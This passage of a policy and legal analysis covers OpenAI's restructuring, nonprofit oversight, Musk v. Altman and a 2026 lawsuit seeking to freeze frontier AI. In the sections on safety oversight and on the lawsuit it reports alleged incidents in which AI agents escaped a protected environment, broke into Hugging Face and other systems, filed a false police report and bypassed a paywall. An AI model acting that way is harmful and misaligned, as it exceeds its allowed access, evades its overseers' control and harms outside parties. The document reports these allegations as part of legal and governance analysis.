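Whitmer then gave a harsher opinion, saying he was not speaking for Hedley, Encode or anyone else in the coalition. He thought the world would have been better off if OpenAI had been forced to be what it set out to be. He based this mostly on how he thought the company had changed over the previous 18 months, but he allowed that the original vision might have been naive.

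Wiblin offered the defence that if OpenAI is more responsible than its rivals, it may be worth giving up exclusive control of AGI so that the company can raise enough money to compete. Whitmer did not think this was crazy, but said he had seen no evidence that investors were holding back much money until OpenAI restructured.

He was probably too sceptical that investment depended on restructuring. On the day of the deal, Lovely reported that SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. Together with the terms that let some investors withdraw, this suggests that a lot of money did depend on some kind of restructuring. But it doesn't mean that investors would have insisted on ending the nonprofit's control of AGI.

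### Whether the old control was real

The comparison with the old structure is the hardest to settle. Wiblin read out a listener's comment that nonprofit control had become "a fiction everyone had stopped pretending to believe". On this view, narrower powers could be an improvement if people took them more seriously. Whitmer wished the premise were false but largely accepted it. He added that a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were regulating OpenAI as a charity, and that now they clearly were.

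The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen also saw the nonprofit's old control as "illusory" because, as its co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But the group rejected the deal outright. In *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is 'Impermissible'*, Weissman accused OpenAI of trying to "entrench the status quo". Public Citizen had already called for the nonprofit's dissolution in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*.

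EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* explains that the coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

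These critics cared most about the charity's independence, while Whitmer's coalition cared most about the nonprofit's control of the business. Giving the money to people with no ties to the company would make sense if the nonprofit could never really control OpenAI. If that control could be made to work, a wealthy independent foundation would be a poor substitute for it, for the reasons the coalition gave in April.

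Weissman overstated his case, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though it could not keep him out. There is also some evidence that the SSC has used its powers. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). We don't know how long or costly the delays were, so it is hard to say whether the committee would block a product worth billions.

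But the listener's argument also has a problem. If the directors did not use their broad powers under the old structure, it is not obvious why nearly the same people would make better use of narrower ones. Any improvement would have to come mainly from the attorneys general, who now have specific promises to enforce. The old powers also had value even if unused, because a more determined board or attorney general could have revived the nonprofit's authority over the LLC. The new structure may well be as good on safety as the old one was in practice, but on other matters the public lost rights that someone might later have enforced.

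Whitmer's public position later became harsher. In September 2026 he and four co-authors called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though they still thought it critical that the nonprofit had kept its responsibility for safety.

### Whether the letters made a difference

Whitmer believed outside pressure had helped a lot, though he said "who knows" exactly how much. His most specific evidence was the word "primacy", which he remembered from one of the agreements. The coalition had used the word in its advocacy, and he did not consider it a standard term. It does not appear in the California memorandum, but Jennings's office used it three times when announcing her decision. This is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, since "primacy" is an ordinary word for putting one thing before another.

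Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than six months before the coalition's first letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that she hired lawyers from Pillsbury as well as the advisers from Moelis. Whitmer acknowledged that the attorneys general could also demand documents that his coalition never saw.

The attorneys general may also have been influenced by reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. After those reports, both wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025, calling the recent deaths "unacceptable" and saying that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely. The reports could explain the agreements' focus on safety just as well as the coalition's letters do.

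The nonprofit's power over the PBC's directors probably owes less to the letters. The signers cite a Financial Times report from February 2025, two months before their first letter, that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover by Musk. The mission-only rule is more likely to have come from the letters, because Delaware law does not require it and the May letter had asked for a certificate that put the mission first. The attorneys general obtained that priority on safety and security, though their own lawyers could have seen the need for it without the coalition's help.

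Whitmer also described a more modest role for the coalition, which tried to save the attorneys general's staff some work and explain why corporate governance mattered more at a company that expected to build AGI. He thought public support had also encouraged officials to stand up to a powerful opponent. That is plausible but hard to prove. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made "several changes" after its discussions with the attorneys general, which shows that they influenced the company but leaves open who had influenced them.

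They also faced pressure from OpenAI. Lovely noted that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. OpenAI's first commitment in the California memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state.

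## Enforcing the agreement, and the turn to lawsuits

Whitmer and his co-signers thought that how OpenAI used its new structure might matter more than the terms of the deal. Their November 2025 Not For Private Gain statement listed five things they hoped to see over the next year: directors who took both of their roles seriously, a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, a properly staffed SSC, and more openness with the public.

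### Five signs to watch

The appointments are the easiest to check. Most of the nonprofit's directors joined its board when it managed a whole business, but its main power is now a veto over safety and security. The signers therefore wanted a new director who knew those subjects. They also wanted a chief executive with similar expertise and no ties to the PBC, which ruled out Altman.

The attorneys general required only part of this. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to give the nonprofit a second director who, like Kolter, did not serve on the PBC's board. The term did not require that director to know anything about AI, and the directors who sit on both boards could still outvote the other two. But the term is easy to enforce, because a court would only have to compare the two boards' membership lists.

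Divided loyalty is much harder to see from outside. The attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties, and the signers asked OpenAI to report publicly on how those directors were managing both roles. The signers thought one of the most important tests was whether the directors would admit it if they could not keep the roles separate.

The signers wanted the SSC to have full-time staff and outside experts. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the committee had twice asked for delays suggests it was more than a rubber stamp. The testimony does not show who did the technical work, or whether the committee would spot a danger that OpenAI's managers had missed.

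That question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a complaint that Whitmer helped bring in November, hundreds of agents had escaped from a supposedly protected environment, and OpenAI did not find out until days later. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the agents, because they were running inside the company. But the SSC also oversees OpenAI's model development and can order safety measures, so it could have demanded better containment.

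OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri disclosed the pause after Florida had asked a judge to restrict the company, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). In his reported remarks, he did not say whether the SSC had any part in the decision. If the committee ordered the pause, the October 2025 agreements worked roughly as Whitmer had hoped. If managers acted because of the lawsuit, the pause would be an argument for going to court.

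The agreements require the PBC to report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of an ordinary PBC. The signers also wanted OpenAI to immediately publish the financial terms of the nonprofit's warrant, the 2024 board resolution that describes the SSC's powers, and any plans for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI could probably meet the yearly requirement without publishing any of these.

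### Who can enforce the agreements

Bonta and Jennings can sue if OpenAI breaks one of its 20 promises, or if the nonprofit's directors breach their duty to the mission. Suppose the SSC approved a dangerous model because a delay would cost the PBC a large contract. An attorney general could sue the SSC's members for putting money ahead of the mission, but would have to prove why they approved the model. The signers therefore wanted the attorneys general to make the SSC record its reasons whenever it made an important decision.

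The agreements also help the two offices monitor OpenAI. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet them twice a year, and senior PBC executives at least quarterly. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any deal that would reduce the nonprofit's rights over the PBC, including a sale of the company, and must pay for experts to help the attorneys general assess the deal. The notice is useful because a court can block a deal more easily than it can undo one.

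Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more in practice than before, even though their legal authority over the business had shrunk. That seems right, provided they heed the signers' warning not to simply accept OpenAI's account of itself. Jennings said in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

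The PBC's shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. While the company is private, they need a 2% stake to do so, which was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Few shareholders own that much, and those who do have little reason to object if OpenAI puts profit first. The nonprofit qualifies with its 26% stake, but most of its directors would have to approve a lawsuit against themselves.

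If OpenAI listed on a stock market, shareholders would need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. If the company were worth $500 billion, $2 million would be 0.0004% of it, so a small pension fund or a few wealthy individuals could sue. Going public would probably put OpenAI under more pressure to make money, but it would also let many more people go to court to defend the mission. Shareholders who thought the board cared too little about profit could use the same right.

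### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued as a donor who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of using the charity to build a for-profit company that abandoned the mission. His two main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning they had misused gifts made for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning they had wrongly profited from those gifts. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos.

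The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

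The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. They also did not reach the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival AI business. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Free Press Journal. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal might be difficult. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is largely a question of fact.

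The jurors considered only Musk's own delay in suing, so the verdict neither supports nor weakens the argument in Whitmer's April 2025 letter, and it does not show that an attorney general would be too late to sue. The trial did give outsiders Kolter's sworn testimony about the SSC's requests, which is better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards.

Whitmer called Musk a "terrible champion of the people" and declined to discuss the litigation at length. LASST's help with Encode's brief shows that Whitmer was willing to support the legal argument against the restructuring, but it doesn't show what he thought of the claim Musk made on his own behalf.

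### The suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists Whitmer as one of their lawyers, alongside Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Jason Harrow, a Los Angeles lawyer. The defendants include OpenAI's nonprofit, which in 2025 Public Citizen had wanted to dissolve and Whitmer's coalition had wanted to strengthen.

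The complaint goes much further than the 2025 letters, which concerned only one company. It says that all five developers "must be stopped". A lawyer writes a complaint to make the clients' case, so the difference is not good evidence that Whitmer has changed his mind.

The legal basis also differs. Unlike charity law, California's Unfair Competition Law applies to any business, and it covers much more than competition. Among other things, it lets people who have lost money or property ask a court to stop business practices that break another law.

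Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an article on an anonymous news site, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

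The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the legal term for harm to the public's health or enjoyment. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026).

The claim about hacking looks the strongest, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to specific cases. The companies can still reply that they never intended the break-ins. The claim about AGI is weaker, since no well-known law forbids developing it. If that claim succeeded, OpenAI would have to abandon the attempt to build AGI described in its Charter. But it could still pursue its mission as Whitmer's coalition interprets it, because that interpretation doesn't require OpenAI to build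 AGI itself.

The complaint begins with the July break-in and says that companies then investigated thousands of similar events. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The news reports it cites for these four incidents are about OpenAI or Anthropic models. The plaintiffs will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX, or will have to rely more on what those companies might do in the future.

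As evidence of future danger, the plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Musk has said that AI could cause "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

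These statements make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but they are weaker evidence that the companies are breaking the law. Altman's remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, the year OpenAI began. An executive can also believe that AI is very dangerous and that the world is safer if his company builds it first. That belief may be self-serving, but it is not an admission of an unlawful business practice.

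The plaintiffs want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than its most capable system on the day they sued. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into stronger models, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Under that wording, ChatGPT and Claude could stay on the market. The order might even allow a company to release a stronger model that it already had but had not released when the suit was filed.

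A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at writing code, or equally capable but ten times cheaper to run. The companies could measure capability on standard tests, but then the court would have to choose the tests and keep them up to date.

### Obstacles in court

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe even before the nonprofits filed their case. The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so this requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds.

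The size of the request is probably a bigger problem. California judges can refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex policy questions that they think belong to legislators or regulators, and whether five of the world's leading AI companies should stop building stronger models is a very large policy question. The plaintiffs can answer that nobody else is deciding it, since neither Congress nor the Trump administration has imposed large-scale regulation. A judge might sympathise but grant only a narrower order, such as one on how the companies contain their agents.

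The administration is holding back out of concern that regulation could help China overtake the United States. An order binding five leading American developers at once would partly answer OpenAI's 2025 argument about falling behind its rivals, because none of the five could gain from another's restraint. But it would not slow developers outside the case, including those in China.

States have asked for similar restrictions on OpenAI alone. Florida sued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. Pusateri replied to Florida that policies should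 "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit is closer to that industry-wide approach than the states' suits are, although Pusateri presumably did not mean that he wanted a freeze.

In another lawsuit, AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the users win, companies that want to slow down may need a law or a court order to do so without legal risk. The nonprofits' suit could lead to such an order, even if the companies don't want one.

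Meta declined to comment on the November suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

### A brief for a disclosure law

LASST has also gone to court on the side of California, whose law AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, is trying to overturn the law, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. According to LawAI, xAI also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

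LASST, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a brief asking the appeal judges to uphold that refusal. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the argument. LASST compares the summaries to ingredient labels, because they contain facts about a product and do not make a company express an opinion. US courts judge such rules by a lenient test, known as *Zauderer* after a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under this test, a state can usually require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if it has a good reason and the burden is not excessive. LASST points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

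This asks much less of the courts than the November suit and has a better chance of success. LASST is defending a law that legislators have already passed, and it wants the judges only to leave the trial court's decision in place. Both cases involve California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state would probably use to enforce AB 2013 because AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own.

According to legal experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling in the appeal might undermine AI disclosure laws across the country, not only those on training data, possibly even if xAI loses. OpenAI's yearly reports on its mission should be safer from such a ruling, because OpenAI agreed to publish them as a condition of its restructuring.
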